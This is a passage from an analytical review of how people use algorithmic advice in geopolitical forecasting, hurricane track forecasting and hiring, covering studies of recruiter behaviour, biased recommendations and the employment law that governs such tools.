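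IARPA, a research agency for the American intelligence services, ran a Hybrid Forecasting Competition to find out whether people and machines could forecast better together. *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) describes one entry, a system called SAGE. Over eight months, 1,085 people used it to make forecasts on 398 real questions.

SAGE showed machine forecasts to people as a starting point and also included them in the formula that combined everyone's answers, which gave more weight to forecasters with better records. The system was more accurate than a comparison group without machine forecasts. Among skilled forecasters, those who saw machine forecasts did better than those who saw only historical data. Including machine forecasts in the formula also helped, and this is easier to rely on than showing them to people, who may ignore them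 out of irritation or copy them out of fatigue.

Language models now let forecasters discuss and dispute the advice they receive. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) gave 991 people six forecasting questions and a chatbot they could consult. Some had an assistant instructed to reason like an expert forecaster. Others had one instructed to be overconfident and to neglect base rates, meaning how often similar events have happened before. A control group had a weaker model that did not offer numerical predictions.

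Both assistants improved accuracy over the control group, by between 24% and 28%. Oddly, the assistant designed to give bad advice did about as well as the one designed to give good advice. One question had an unusually large effect on the results, and without it the improvement was 41% with the good assistant and 29% with the bad one. This ranking is more believable, but the researchers did not plan the analysis in advance, and six questions are very few. Even the bad assistant may have supplied useful facts or made people think for longer. The comparison with the control group also does not show whether people forecast better than the assistant would have alone.

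Language models have a similar problem when they are given human forecasts. In *Wisdom of the silicon crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 and Claude 2 the median forecast of a human crowd. The models revised their answers and became between 17% and 28% more accurate, but averaging the human and machine forecasts would have been more accurate still. Averaging probably worked better here than in the supermarket example because neither side had a clear piece of private information to add, so there was mostly error to cancel out.

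Both models are now very old, and it has since become harder for a person to make a useful contribution. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported results from ForecastBench, an ongoing test with questions about future events. Superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments, had an average squared error of 0.081, compared with 0.101 for the best language model. The institute projected that models would catch up around late 2026. If they have, the most important question is whether the person improves on the model, and studies that compare assisted people with unassisted people don't answer it.

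### The National Hurricane Center

When a tropical storm forms in the Atlantic or the eastern Pacific, specialists at the US National Hurricane Center issue an official forecast of its path and strength every six hours, for up to five days ahead. They work from several kinds of computer models. Some solve the physical equations of the atmosphere, some rely on statistics from past storms, and "consensus" aids combine the other models' forecasts. After each season, the center measures the distance between each forecast position and the storm's actual position. Unlike bail decisions or stock orders, these forecasts don't affect the outcome.

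For years, the specialists could say that their forecasts were at least as good as any guidance they used. From 2023 to 2025, the official Atlantic track forecasts were about as skilful as the best consensus aids, and the best individual model with a record covering all three seasons was about 5% less skilful, according to Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*. In 2025 the center began using AI models in its daily work, including one from Google DeepMind. These models learn patterns from decades of weather records and run much faster than physical models.

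The table compares average track errors in 2025, in nautical miles, for the forecasts where both the center and DeepMind's model made a prediction.

| Hours ahead | Atlantic, official | Atlantic, DeepMind | Eastern Pacific, official | Eastern Pacific, DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
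| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

From 24 to 72 hours ahead in the Atlantic, the model's errors were 15% to 18% smaller than the specialists', a bigger difference than Cangialosi and colleagues suggest when they call the model "slightly" better at shorter range. The specialists were a little more accurate at five days in the Atlantic, but the model outperformed them by 22% at that range in the eastern Pacific, even though they had one of their best seasons on record there.

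The National Hurricane Center's own figures for storm tracks in 2025 contradict its public claim that the official forecast surpasses any individual model. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett makes this claim and encourages readers to focus on the official forecast for that reason.

The gap seems to have grown in 2026. Through September 6, DeepMind's model beat the official track forecasts by as much as 30% at five days across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, according to figures that James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, shared with Local 10 (*The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition*, 2026). *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports that the model was still ahead in mid-October. By then it had also predicted, three days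 in advance, the time of Hurricane Isaias's landfall in Florida to within a few hours, while the ensembles of the main American and European physical models predicted landfall at least a day too late.

These 2026 figures are preliminary. The center published its 2025 results at the end of March 2026, so its own assessment of this season is probably some months away. The Atlantic had ten named storms and only one hurricane, Isaias, while the eastern Pacific had 20 named storms and ten hurricanes, according to Commander (2026) in *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over*. Most of the evidence therefore comes from the Pacific, where the model already had its largest lead.

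The specialists can look at DeepMind's output while preparing the official forecast, so they are forecasting with algorithmic advice. They would have had smaller track errors if they had copied it, just as Green and Chen's participants would have done better to copy the risk score. In 2025 they had a good reason not to, because the model was new and had no record. Nobody knows in advance which model will have the best season, and blending several protects against picking the wrong one. The center added DeepMind's model to some of its consensus aids in 2026. But now that the model has been ahead for two seasons, caution about an unproven model explains less of the difference between its errors and those of the official forecast.

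Another reason is that the center wants its forecasts to be steady as well as accurate. Individual models can "wildly flip" from one run to the next, as the center's operations chief, Dan Brown, explains in eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). Officials deciding whether to evacuate a county need a forecast that doesn't swing every six hours. So if a model moves a storm's path 60 miles to the east, a specialist may move the official path 30 miles and wait. This leaves the official forecast 30 miles behind for six hours if the next run confirms the shift, but spares the public most of a false alarm if the next run reverses it.

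Hurricane Lowell, which brushed Hawaii in September 2026, shows the trade-off between accuracy and steadiness. DeepMind's model had by far the lowest average track error, but its early forecasts jumped around while the official one moved steadily east. Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. Local 10 reports that the center knowingly gives up some accuracy for this steadiness. The lost accuracy then results from a choice about what a forecast is for, much like a judge's choice to sentence young people leniently.

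But without further evidence, steadiness can't justify the whole gap. A computer can also smooth a forecast, for example by averaging a model's last two runs. If a smoothed version of DeepMind's forecast were both steadier and more accurate than the official one, the specialists' adjustments to the track would be hard to defend. The center could test this with existing data, since it already measures how much forecasts change from one run to the next.

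The evidence for the specialists is stronger for a storm's intensity, meaning its wind speed. In 2025 the official intensity forecasts were about as accurate as DeepMind's in the Atlantic and more accurate at every range in the eastern Pacific, where their average error two days ahead was 10.3 knots, against 11.5 for DeepMind's. From 2023 to 2025 the specialists also detected more cases of rapid intensification, when a storm's winds strengthen by at least 30 knots in a day, than the models available to them at the time. Brown's account of the job suggests that this is because specialists study live data from aircraft and satellites to work out a storm's current structure, which he says an algorithm does not do. For intensity, they may therefore have information the algorithm lacks, like the planner who knows about the promotion.

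## The case for studying hiring in the same way

Recruiters, like hurricane forecasters, often decide with an algorithm's output in front of them. They get much less feedback than forecasters do, because an employer that turns an applicant away never finds out how well that person would have done the job. Hiring also involves many small decisions by different people, so researchers have to work out which of those decisions the algorithm informs before they can measure its effect.

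### From job advert to offer

*Help Wanted* (Rieke and Bogen, 2018), a report for the American research and advocacy group Upturn, divides hiring into four stages: sourcing, screening, interviewing and selection. An algorithm can contribute to each.

| Stage | What people decide | What an algorithm may supply |
|---|---|---|
| Finding candidates | Where to advertise and whom to contact | A choice of who sees the advert, search terms, or a ranked list of profiles |
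| Screening | Which applicants go further | A filter for minimum requirements, a match rating, or a score from a test or game |
| Interviewing | Who answers well | A score for a recorded video interview |
| Choosing | Who gets an offer, and on what terms | An estimate of future performance or salary demands |

Employers adopted much of this software because online job boards made it easy to apply for many jobs at once. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2020) cites a study in which recruiters for software jobs spent a median of 31 seconds on each résumé. It also cites a 2021 survey of employers in the United States, Britain and Germany, 94% of whom used some automated tool to filter or rank candidates.

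### Fifteen recruiters and HR professionals

Li, Lassiter and colleagues interviewed 15 recruiters and human resources professionals between June and September 2020 for *Algorithmic Hiring in Practice* (2021). Eight mainly discussed software for finding candidates, and seven discussed software for assessing them.

Two recruiters of technical staff used search software in opposite ways. One pressed "like" on suggested profiles to train the software, and personally paid for a tool when the employer would not. After this recruiter liked several people from Google, the tool suggested only people from Google. The other recruiter wrote keyword searches by hand and refused to rate suggestions, partly out of worry that ratings would change what colleagues saw on a shared account. This recruiter had often hired people who met only 75–80% of the requirements on paper and then thrived, and worried that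 an algorithm would leave them out. But loose searches produced poor top results, so the recruiter had to read profiles much further down the list.

The second recruiter's habits resemble the foot-dragging that Christin observed in newsrooms and courts. This recruiter had noticed vendors removing manual search options, which may be making foot-dragging harder.

The recruiter who had willingly trained the search tool bypassed the company's automated assessment for one candidate. Strong candidates kept refusing to take it, so the recruiter used an override and asked one of them the questions in person. The recruiter called that candidate "the best hire I made". A recruiter's general attitude to algorithms may therefore be a poor guide to how they will treat a particular tool.

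Recruiters using assessment software took less part in evaluating candidates as the number of vacancies rose, from several dozen posts at one agency to thousands of identical call-centre jobs at a multinational. One manager set a cutoff score after looking at how many people had completed the test and how their scores were spread. An analyst at another organisation said that staff rarely reviewed the lowest-scoring candidates. Yet a consultant trained in workplace psychology insisted that such scores were only "supplemental information", not a threshold. The contrast looks like decoupling, although the accounts come from different organisations.

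The study draws only a little on research about advice in other fields. Li, Lassiter and colleagues cite work on complacency and automation bias, a review of human–AI interaction in medicine, and a study of software for mental health care, but not Green and Chen, Christin or the forecasting literature. Their interviews are good evidence that recruiters work around these tools, but not of how much the tools change who gets hired, because nobody recorded whom the recruiters would have chosen without them. The sample is also small, and only a few participants demonstrated the software.

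### The argument for extending the framework

Green and Chen meant their framework to apply beyond courts. In *Disparate Interactions*, they named predictions used in hiring as another case in which researchers knew a lot about the algorithms but little about whether they improved decisions. A few weeks earlier, Rieke and Bogen had warned that ranked lists and scores might influence recruiters "more than we realize", and that too little was known about how recruiters act on them. *What You See Is What You Get?* (2019) then applied the term "algorithm-in-the-loop" to systems in which an algorithm selects a slate of candidates and a person chooses from it.

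Together, these works support an argument with three premises:

- Most hiring tools advise, and people do the hiring.
- Who gets hired therefore depends on how recruiters respond to the advice.
- Researchers can measure that response with methods developed for courts and forecasting.

If the premises hold, testing a hiring algorithm on its own isn't enough. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied 4 million applications screened by one vendor's algorithms. About 26% of applications from Black applicants went to positions where the screening disadvantaged Black applicants under American discrimination standards. Among people who applied to ten positions, the algorithms recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, more than chance would produce. These figures describe recommendations, so the effect on careers also depends on how employers used them.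 In a survey of the field, Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, concluded that nobody yet knew whether algorithmic hiring could be less biased than low-tech alternatives.

### Rejections that nobody reviews

The premise that hiring tools advise people holds for offers but not for many rejections. Li, Raymond and Bergman note that algorithms rarely make the final hiring decision. Rieke and Bogen write that the tools "often automate rejections", usually early on, by withholding an advert from some people or screening out applicants as lacking the minimum qualifications. Rejections are also in effect automated if staff never open the files below a cutoff.

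Even if this objection holds, a person still makes a decision by choosing the cutoff, and the manager in the interview study chose it after seeing the scores. Researchers should therefore study how employers set cutoffs as well as how recruiters treat individual candidates.

They also need to know what recruiters would have done with the files they never saw. Li, Lassiter and colleagues suggest having a person evaluate a random sample of the candidates below the threshold. Suppose that 1,000 people apply and 200 score above the cutoff. The recruiter reads those 200 and advances 50. The employer then mixes in 80 random files from the other 800, without marking them or showing any scores, and the recruiter advances four of them. At that rate, the recruiter would have advanced about 40 of the 800. The cutoff would therefore remove nearly as many acceptable candidates as the whole process advances,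 and a study of the top 200 would miss them. With only 80 files the estimate is rough, and the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to 100.

Sampling can't recover people who never saw the advert. To study them, researchers would need records from the advertising platform. Rieke and Bogen describe these tools as exceedingly difficult to study from outside.

### Limited places and shared decisions

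A judge can release every defendant on a morning's list, but a recruiter with four interview slots can't interview ten people. Giving one candidate a slot takes it from another, which complicates case-by-case randomisation like Dane County's, because advice about one candidate can change the outcome for others.

Suppose ten applicants compete for four interviews, and the recruiter sees scores for a random five. The recruiter feels safer choosing applicants with scores, so their chance of an interview rises from 40% to 60%, while the other five applicants' chance falls to 20%. A researcher comparing the two groups would conclude that showing a score raises a candidate's chance by 40 percentage points. But if the recruiter saw all ten scores, the average chance would still be 40%. Researchers should randomise whole vacancies, so that the recruiter sees scores for all the applicants or none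 of them, and compare the shortlists. This takes many more applicants, because each vacancy counts as one case.

The influence formula has to change too, because recruiters usually pick candidates rather than estimate probabilities. One option is to count how many candidates a recruiter's shortlist shares with the algorithm's. If recruiters without advice pick two of the algorithm's top five on average, and recruiters with advice pick four, the influence is (4 − 2) / (5 − 2), or about 0.67. Like the original formula, this becomes unstable when recruiters already agree with the algorithm before seeing its advice.

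Counting names also gives every swap equal weight. Rieke and Bogen warn that scores and rankings can exaggerate trivial differences between similar candidates. To test for this, researchers could shuffle the order of candidates whose scores are nearly equal. If recruiters still favour whoever appears at the top, they are responding to position on the screen rather than to a real difference in the prediction.

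Several people may also share the decision. *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) describes how this works at Jobindex, a Danish recruitment agency. An algorithm gives recruiters a list of suggested candidates before they search a database of more than 160,000 CVs. The recruiters contact the people they shortlist and encourage them to apply. The client companies never see the algorithm's suggestions.

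A recruiter's response to the algorithm therefore only partly determines who gets hired. Better suggestions might lead recruiters to contact twice as many women without changing who gets hired, if few of those women apply or the client rejects most of them. But a client that relies on the agency's shortlist can't choose someone the recruiter left off it, so recruiters' responses still help determine who has a chance of being hired. To measure their effect on hiring itself, researchers would need to follow the same candidates through contact, application, interview and offer, and record who saw the algorithm's output at each step.

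### No agreed measure of a good hire

In the bail experiments, a defendant either violated the terms of release or did not, but employers have no such standard. Rieke and Bogen list performance reviews, output, promotion, discipline and length of stay among the measures employers use, and each can mislead. If managers' reviews favour men, a model trained on them may predict that men will perform better. One employer that wanted staff to stay longer found that distance from work best predicted length of stay, but distance was also strongly correlated with race. A recruiter who ignores a low score for someone with a long commute might be right to do so, but would look less accurate when judged by length of stay.

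Missing outcomes are a bigger problem in hiring than in bail cases, because most defendants in the courts described earlier went free before trial, whereas an employer may reject hundreds of applicants for each one it hires.

Li, Raymond and Bergman show how much researchers can still learn. They used records of applications for professional jobs at a large American company, and defined a good interview choice as someone who went on to receive and accept an offer. They knew this outcome only for people the company had interviewed, so they tried three approaches:

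- They looked only at people the company had interviewed, and checked whether those with high algorithmic scores were hired more often.
- They estimated outcomes for the others from interviewed applicants with similar records. This works if the recruiters saw nothing important that the researchers didn't, which is plausible here because the recruiters had mostly the same résumé information and never met the applicants.
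- They used the fact that the company assigned applicants at random to résumé screeners, some stricter than others. If screeners could spot talent that the data missed, people who got past a strict one should have done better. They did not.

The last approach resembles the one Angelova and colleagues used to study bail judges, so at least one method from the courts can also be used to study hiring. The algorithms did better than the recruiters under all three approaches. By the second approach, the company would have hired 32% of the applicants chosen by a conventional algorithm, compared with 10% of those chosen by its recruiters.

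The conventional algorithm also cut the share of interviewees who were Black or Hispanic from 9.4% to 4.2%. A different algorithm, designed to explore, raised it to 24.3%, with an estimated 27% of its choices hired. Suppose two applicants each have a predicted 20% chance of being hired, but the model's data include thousands of people like the first and very few like the second, whose real chance might be 5% or 40%. A conventional algorithm would rank them equally, while the exploring one would rank the second higher because that interview would provide more information. This partly answers the complaint that employers learn nothing about the people they reject, since the exploring algorithm is designed to select some applicants whom others would pass over.

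These results compare algorithms with recruiters who worked without them, so they don't show what recruiters would do with the algorithms' advice. The measure of success also depends on the company's own offers. If its interviewers were biased, an algorithm that accurately predicted their biased decisions would score highly. Li, Raymond and Bergman also checked performance ratings and promotions, and the results were encouraging, but these data covered only a small group of people the company had hired.

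Researchers can use influence, deviation and each group's interview rate to measure whether advice changes hiring, and for whom, even where nobody agrees on what a good hire is. Claims that advice improves hiring need a stated definition of quality, and preferably results for several definitions.

### Tools that learn from recruiters

Hiring software may adapt to its users much faster than the risk scores used in court, where a judge's disagreement with one score doesn't change the next. The recruiter who liked Google employees found this, and one manager in the interview study used an assessment tool that adjusted its scoring whenever staff entered their own marks.

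This makes agreement hard to interpret. If a recruiter and a tool agree on 50% of candidates in January and 70% in June, the recruiter may have started to follow the tool, or the tool may have learned the recruiter's preferences. Researchers can tell these explanations apart if the vendor keeps old versions of the tool. Bommasani and colleagues calculated how applicants would have fared at positions they never applied for, which was possible because the algorithms they studied always give the same output for the same input. A researcher could similarly run January's version on June's candidates. If the recruiter also agrees with the old version 70% of the time, the tool's learning can't explain the rise.

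Recruiters may also choose when to look at the advice. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) explains that recruiters at Jobindex decide job by job whether to open the recommendations, often based on the industry and how hard the job seems to fill. A simple comparison of jobs with and without advice would therefore mix the effect of the advice with differences between the jobs. Assigning access at random would solve this, but researchers would still have to record whether recruiters opened the recommendations.

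### Employment law on advisory tools

How recruiters use these tools can also determine an employer's legal duties. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, applies to tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretion in employment decisions. Employers must have such a tool independently audited for bias every year, publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. Under the city's 2023 rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those reached by people.

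An employer can therefore avoid the audit by treating the score as one factor among several. To check whether its recruiters really do so, it could measure the score's influence by giving them identical applications with different scores. It has little reason to run this test, because a strong effect would be evidence that the law applies.

The audit covers the tool's results by sex and race, but not how recruiters respond to them. Suppose 100 white and 100 Black candidates apply, and the tool recommends 50 of the white candidates and 45 of the Black candidates. The ratio of the two rates is 0.9. As a rule of thumb, American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, so the tool would look fine in an audit. If recruiters then interview 30 of the recommended white candidates, 18 of the recommended Black candidates and nobody else, the ratio for the whole process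 falls to 0.6, which the audit would not measure.

California's rules leave less room to argue about how much weight a score carries. Regulations from the state's Civil Rights Council, in force since October 2025, apply discrimination law to automated systems that make employment decisions or facilitate human ones. A system can be covered even if recruiters give its output little weight.

The EU's AI Act classifies software that filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk, which brings duties such as human oversight. The Act exempts listed systems that don't materially influence decisions, unless they profile people, so software that scores applicants will seldom qualify. The duties for hiring tools were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment from the Digital Omnibus package, in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 (National Law Review, *EU Digital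 Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

An important American case is a lawsuit against Workday, whose software many employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none. He says he sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection within the hour. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (Lin, 2024), the judge let claims that the tools had a discriminatory effect go forward. The judge reasoned that American discrimination law also covers an employer's agents, and that Workday might be one if employers had delegated the rejection of applicants to its software.

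Workday replied that it does not recommend or screen out anyone, and that customers can turn off or ignore its AI features. One feature rates how well an applicant's skills match a job as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". In its *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that taking part in a decision covers more than rejecting people automatically. It let the age claim proceed on behalf of applicants over 40 generally, however much weight each employer gave the recommendations. The order allows the plaintiffs to notify other applicants, and Workday can challenge the grouping later.

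In June 2026, the court also let claims under California law proceed, including those of people who lived and applied for jobs outside the state, according to *The Class Action Weekly Wire* (2026), a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris. The court has not ruled in any of these decisions on whether the tools discriminate. Workday has also argued that the federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants sue over discriminatory effects alone, and HR Dive reports that two federal appeals courts have taken that view.

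The plaintiffs will eventually have to show that Workday's tools caused the disparity they allege. The court can compare the ratings of older and younger applicants without knowing how closely each employer followed the ratings. But it may need that information to decide whether a low rating kept someone from getting a job, since a rating that no recruiter opened and no filter used could hardly have affected the decision.

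## What recruiters do with algorithmic recommendations

A list of suggested candidates is a kind of advice, because it determines whom a recruiter can choose. Most of the evidence on how people respond to such lists, and to explicit recommendations, comes from online experiments that involve no actual hiring. A few studies of professional recruiters and real employers have found somewhat different results.

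### Balanced lists

*What You See Is What You Get?* tested whether people choose equal numbers of men and women from a list with equal numbers of both. More than 4,900 people on Mechanical Turk each read eight fictional profiles for one of 14 professions and ranked the four they would recommend to a friend. The researchers assigned names and pronouns at random, so the same profile could belong to a man on one list and a woman on another. In the main tests, the lists were 25%, 50% or 75% female.

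Someone who ignores gender will often pick unequal numbers of men and women by chance. There are 70 ways to choose four people from a list of four women and four men, and only one gives four women, so about 1.4% of participants would choose four women if gender made no difference. The researchers compared people's choices with this kind of chance distribution.

For ten of the 14 professions, participants' choices from balanced lists matched the distribution expected by chance. Only 3.5% of American plumbers are women, but women made up 50% of the people chosen as plumbers. For orthopaedic surgeons, the figures were 5.3% and 47%. Choices for the other four professions were biased. Women received 60% of the choices for obstetrician-gynaecologists, with 16% of participants choosing four women, and 58% of the choices for nannies. Participants slightly favoured men as urologists and dermatologists.

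The preference for female gynaecologists and nannies came mainly from female participants and persisted when the researchers changed the share of women on the list. Participants were choosing someone for a friend, and many said a friend would want a female gynaecologist. A patient may reasonably have that preference, but a hospital recruiter would need a much better reason to act on it.

In seven professions, including plumbing and software engineering, participants showed no bias with any of the three lists and roughly reproduced the proportions they saw. A balanced list therefore seems to work mostly by changing who is available, without changing anyone's preferences. Whoever designs the list thus has a lot of power over who gets picked. LinkedIn's search tool for recruiters, for example, adjusts each page so that the share of women matches their share among all profiles that fit the search.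 If that share is 20%, a neutral recruiter will pick about 20% women, compared with about 50% from a balanced list. Few employers hiring plumbers could find enough women to fill a balanced list.

The researchers also suggest that people are less biased about their first choice, since none of the four biases was statistically significant among first choices. This is weak evidence because the test included only 100 choices instead of 400. For gynaecologists, women received 59% of first choices, almost the same as their 60% of all choices.

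### Accurate models and persuasive models

The lists in that experiment came from the researchers. In *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring*, Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2022) instead gave Mechanical Turk participants recommendations from working models. Participants saw eight real biographies with the name and job title removed. Four described people in one occupation, such as surgeons, and four described people in another that models often confuse with it, such as physicians. Participants had to pick the four surgeons, so guessing would find half of them on average.

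Some participants had no advice. Others saw four picks from a neural network, a simpler "bag-of-words" model, or a program that chose at random. A bag-of-words model gives each word a weight and adds up the weights, ignoring word order. The screen looked the same whichever model made the picks, and showed no reasons or confidence levels. The table shows the share of correct candidates found.

| | People alone | Network alone | People with network | Bag-of-words alone | People with bag-of-words |
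|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney | 60% | 79% | 66% | 78% | 70% |
| Paralegal | 60% | 87% | 68% | 78% | 70% |
| Physician | 52% | 85% | 61% | 85% | 66% |
| Surgeon | 61% | 89% | 68% | 82% | 74% |
| Professor | 59% | 85% | 70% | 87% | 75% |
| Teacher | 53% | 86% | 61% | 87% | 74% |

For surgeons, the network alone performed better than the bag-of-words model alone, but it improved people's decisions less. Green and Chen's measure divides people's improvement with a model by the model's own advantage over unaided people. It was (68 − 61) / (89 − 61) = 0.25 for the network and (74 − 61) / (82 − 61) = 0.62 for the bag-of-words model. In every occupation, people using either model did worse than that model alone.

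People got more from the bag-of-words model because they followed it more often. When it was wrong about a profile in the surgeon task, they followed it 81% of the time, compared with 65% for the network. The accuracy figures imply that they also followed more of its correct advice, about 86% compared with 72%. For the bag-of-words model, these rates give 0.82 × 0.86 + 0.18 × 0.19 = 0.74, the share in the table. Following the advice more often helped because both models were much better at the task than people.

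It is less clear why people found the bag-of-words model more convincing. Peng and colleagues suggest that its reliance on individual words makes it easier to understand. But participants saw only its picks for a single list of eight people, which is very little evidence of how a model works. Its mistakes may instead have looked more plausible. For example, a physician's biography that mentions surgery several times could mislead both a word-counting model and a hurried reader. People working without advice agreed with the two models about equally often, which counts against this explanation, but that comparison covers all the profiles, not just the ones the models got wrong.

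The two models also had different effects on gender bias, which Peng and colleagues measured as the difference between the percentage of women and the percentage of men correctly identified. Without advice, people correctly identified female paralegals 9 percentage points more often than male ones, and female teachers 10 points more often. With the network's advice, no occupation had a significant gap. With the bag-of-words model's advice, the gap in favour of female paralegals was 15 points, and male surgeons had a 16-point advantage, the same as in the model's own choices.

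Peng and colleagues conclude that an unbiased network corrected people's bias, but their results include significant gender gaps in the network's own choices for paralegals, physicians and surgeons. People who saw the random program's picks found male surgeons 13 points more often than female ones, although random picks are very unlikely to have made them favour men. If a gap that large can appear for an unrelated reason, the 16-point gap with the bag-of-words model is only moderate evidence that people adopted the model's bias.

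### Racially biased recommendations

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) deliberately built bias into the recommendations. The 528 online participants whose data were usable screened résumés for 16 occupations, half of them high-status, such as construction manager, and half low-status, such as housekeeper. Each list contained five men: two qualified white candidates, two equally qualified candidates who were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, and one unqualified candidate. Names and membership of student or cultural groups indicated race. Participants had four minutes to choose three candidates. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate therefore had to choose two from one racial group and one from the other.

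The recommendations came from a simulated AI. In the moderate condition, the researchers either copied or reversed the racial preferences they had found when three real language models ranked résumés. In the severe condition, the AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. The table gives the estimated chance that a participant chose more white candidates.

| Recommendations in favour of white candidates | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
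|---|---|---|
| No advice given | 49% | 41% |
| One candidate from each group recommended | 49% | 54% |
| All | 90% | 85% |
| About three-quarters | 75% | 70% |
| About a quarter | 25% | 23% |
| None | 9% | 14% |

Without advice, or with neutral advice, participants chose candidates from each group at rates that did not differ significantly. With moderately biased advice, they chose the groups in almost exactly the same proportions as the AI did. They followed severely biased advice about 85% to 91% of the time. They followed the AI about equally whichever group it favoured, whereas Green and Chen's participants responded differently to the same risk score for Black and white defendants.

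People were therefore only slightly more likely to resist the advice when its bias was more severe. Part of that difference may be arithmetic. If all the advice favours one group, every independent choice lowers the rate of agreement. If the advice is mixed, people depart from it in both directions, and the departures partly cancel out.

The four main candidates were about equally good, so participants needed some way to break the tie, and following the AI's advice was not obviously foolish. Each participant saw only one severely biased list, which is too little to reveal that an AI prefers white candidates in general. Recruiters might resist more when the AI passes over someone who is clearly better. But close calls are common in recruitment, and a slight influence on each one can add up to a large difference between groups.

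Thinking the advice was poor only partly reduced its influence. When severely biased advice favoured non-white candidates, people who called it poor were still 44.6% less likely to prefer white candidates for high-status jobs. Hiring experience and familiarity with AI in hiring made no clear difference, although Wilson and colleagues describe this part of the analysis as exploratory.

They also tested the effect of an implicit association test, an exercise that some companies use in bias training. It measures how quickly people sort words and pictures, for example when white faces and high-status words share a key. People who are faster with that pairing may associate the two. Some participants took the test before screening résumés and the others took it afterwards.

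Taking the test first seemed to increase choices that went against racial stereotypes by about 13%. For high-status jobs, for example, the preference for Black candidates rose by 13.0% and for Hispanic candidates by 12.7%. The effect of task order depended significantly on the job's status, but no individual comparison was significant. The analysis also found no sign that the test made people follow biased advice less. The test may have changed which candidates they preferred without changing the AI's influence.

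### Professional recruiters with better and worse AI

Professional recruiters know more about hiring than most participants in online experiments, but they may pay less attention once they have a good tool. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua argues that better AI can therefore lead to worse decisions. Suppose a careful check always gives the right answer, but a recruiter thinks it is worth the effort only if the AI has more than a 20% chance of being wrong. If the AI is right 75% of the time, the recruiter checks every recommendation and makes no mistakes. If that AI is replaced by one that is right 85% of the time, the recruiter stops checking and gets 15% of cases wrong.

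To test the theory, Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters from a freelance platform to review 44 applications each for a software engineering job. The study falls between a laboratory experiment and a field experiment, though Dell'Acqua calls it a field experiment. The recruiters did their usual kind of work for their usual pay, plus a bonus for accuracy, but the applications were artificial. The applications used data from an OECD survey that had tested people's maths, and the recruiters were told to judge maths ability alone, so every application had a correct answer.

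The experiment randomly assigned each recruiter either no AI or an AI that was right about 75%, 85% or nearly 100% of the time. The instructions stated the AI's accuracy, and recruiters practised on 12 applications with feedback. The results below cover the other 32 applications and include only the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check.

| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Near-perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
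| Correct decisions | 72% | 75% | 74% | 85% |
| Recommendations followed | | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent much more time on each application, although they didn't clearly click on more of its sections. The evidence that they made better decisions is weak. Their one-point lead in correct decisions over recruiters with the 85% AI could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). They scored about 7.4, compared with 7.2, on a 10-point measure that also took account of confidence, but this difference was of borderline statistical significance.

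The table also fits the image of a sleeping driver rather badly. Recruiters with the 85% AI were right 74% of the time, but would have been right 85% of the time if they had copied every recommendation, so their main problem was that they rejected too much good advice. The 85% AI alone was about ten percentage points more accurate than recruiters with either imperfect AI, so it would be a mistake for an employer to buy a worse AI because of this result.

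That comparison might have a different result in ordinary recruitment. The recruiters had only part of each applicant's record and could not speak to anyone, so their extra effort was unlikely to reveal anything the AI had missed. A recruiter who can spend ten minutes phoning a candidate's former manager may learn more than these recruiters did in ten seconds of checking.

The 75%-accurate AI raised experienced recruiters' accuracy by about 3 points and hardly helped less experienced ones. The near-perfect AI helped the less experienced recruiters more, raising their accuracy by 17 points, compared with 11 for experienced recruiters. Dell'Acqua attributes this pattern to experienced recruiters' habit of thinking for themselves, which helps when the AI is weak but hurts when it is almost never wrong. The estimates for these smaller groups are imprecise, but the explanation is plausible.

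### Evidence from employers

Studies of real hiring can track people after they are hired, but researchers usually have less control over who sees the advice. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied managers in 15 service-sector firms that used job tests, in which an algorithm weighted applicants' answers to multiple-choice questions. Managers could make exceptions by hiring against the test's ranking. According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI recruitment, higher rates of apparent exceptions were associated with worse hires on average.

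This is evidence against the idea that managers mostly override a test because they know better, but it doesn't show that each exception was a mistake. A manager in a town with few applicants may make more exceptions and also end up with weaker staff, because the best candidates have taken jobs elsewhere. The review warns against concluding that less human discretion is always better. It mentions an online labour market where algorithmic recommendations led employers to fill more of their vacancies, though not necessarily with good matches.

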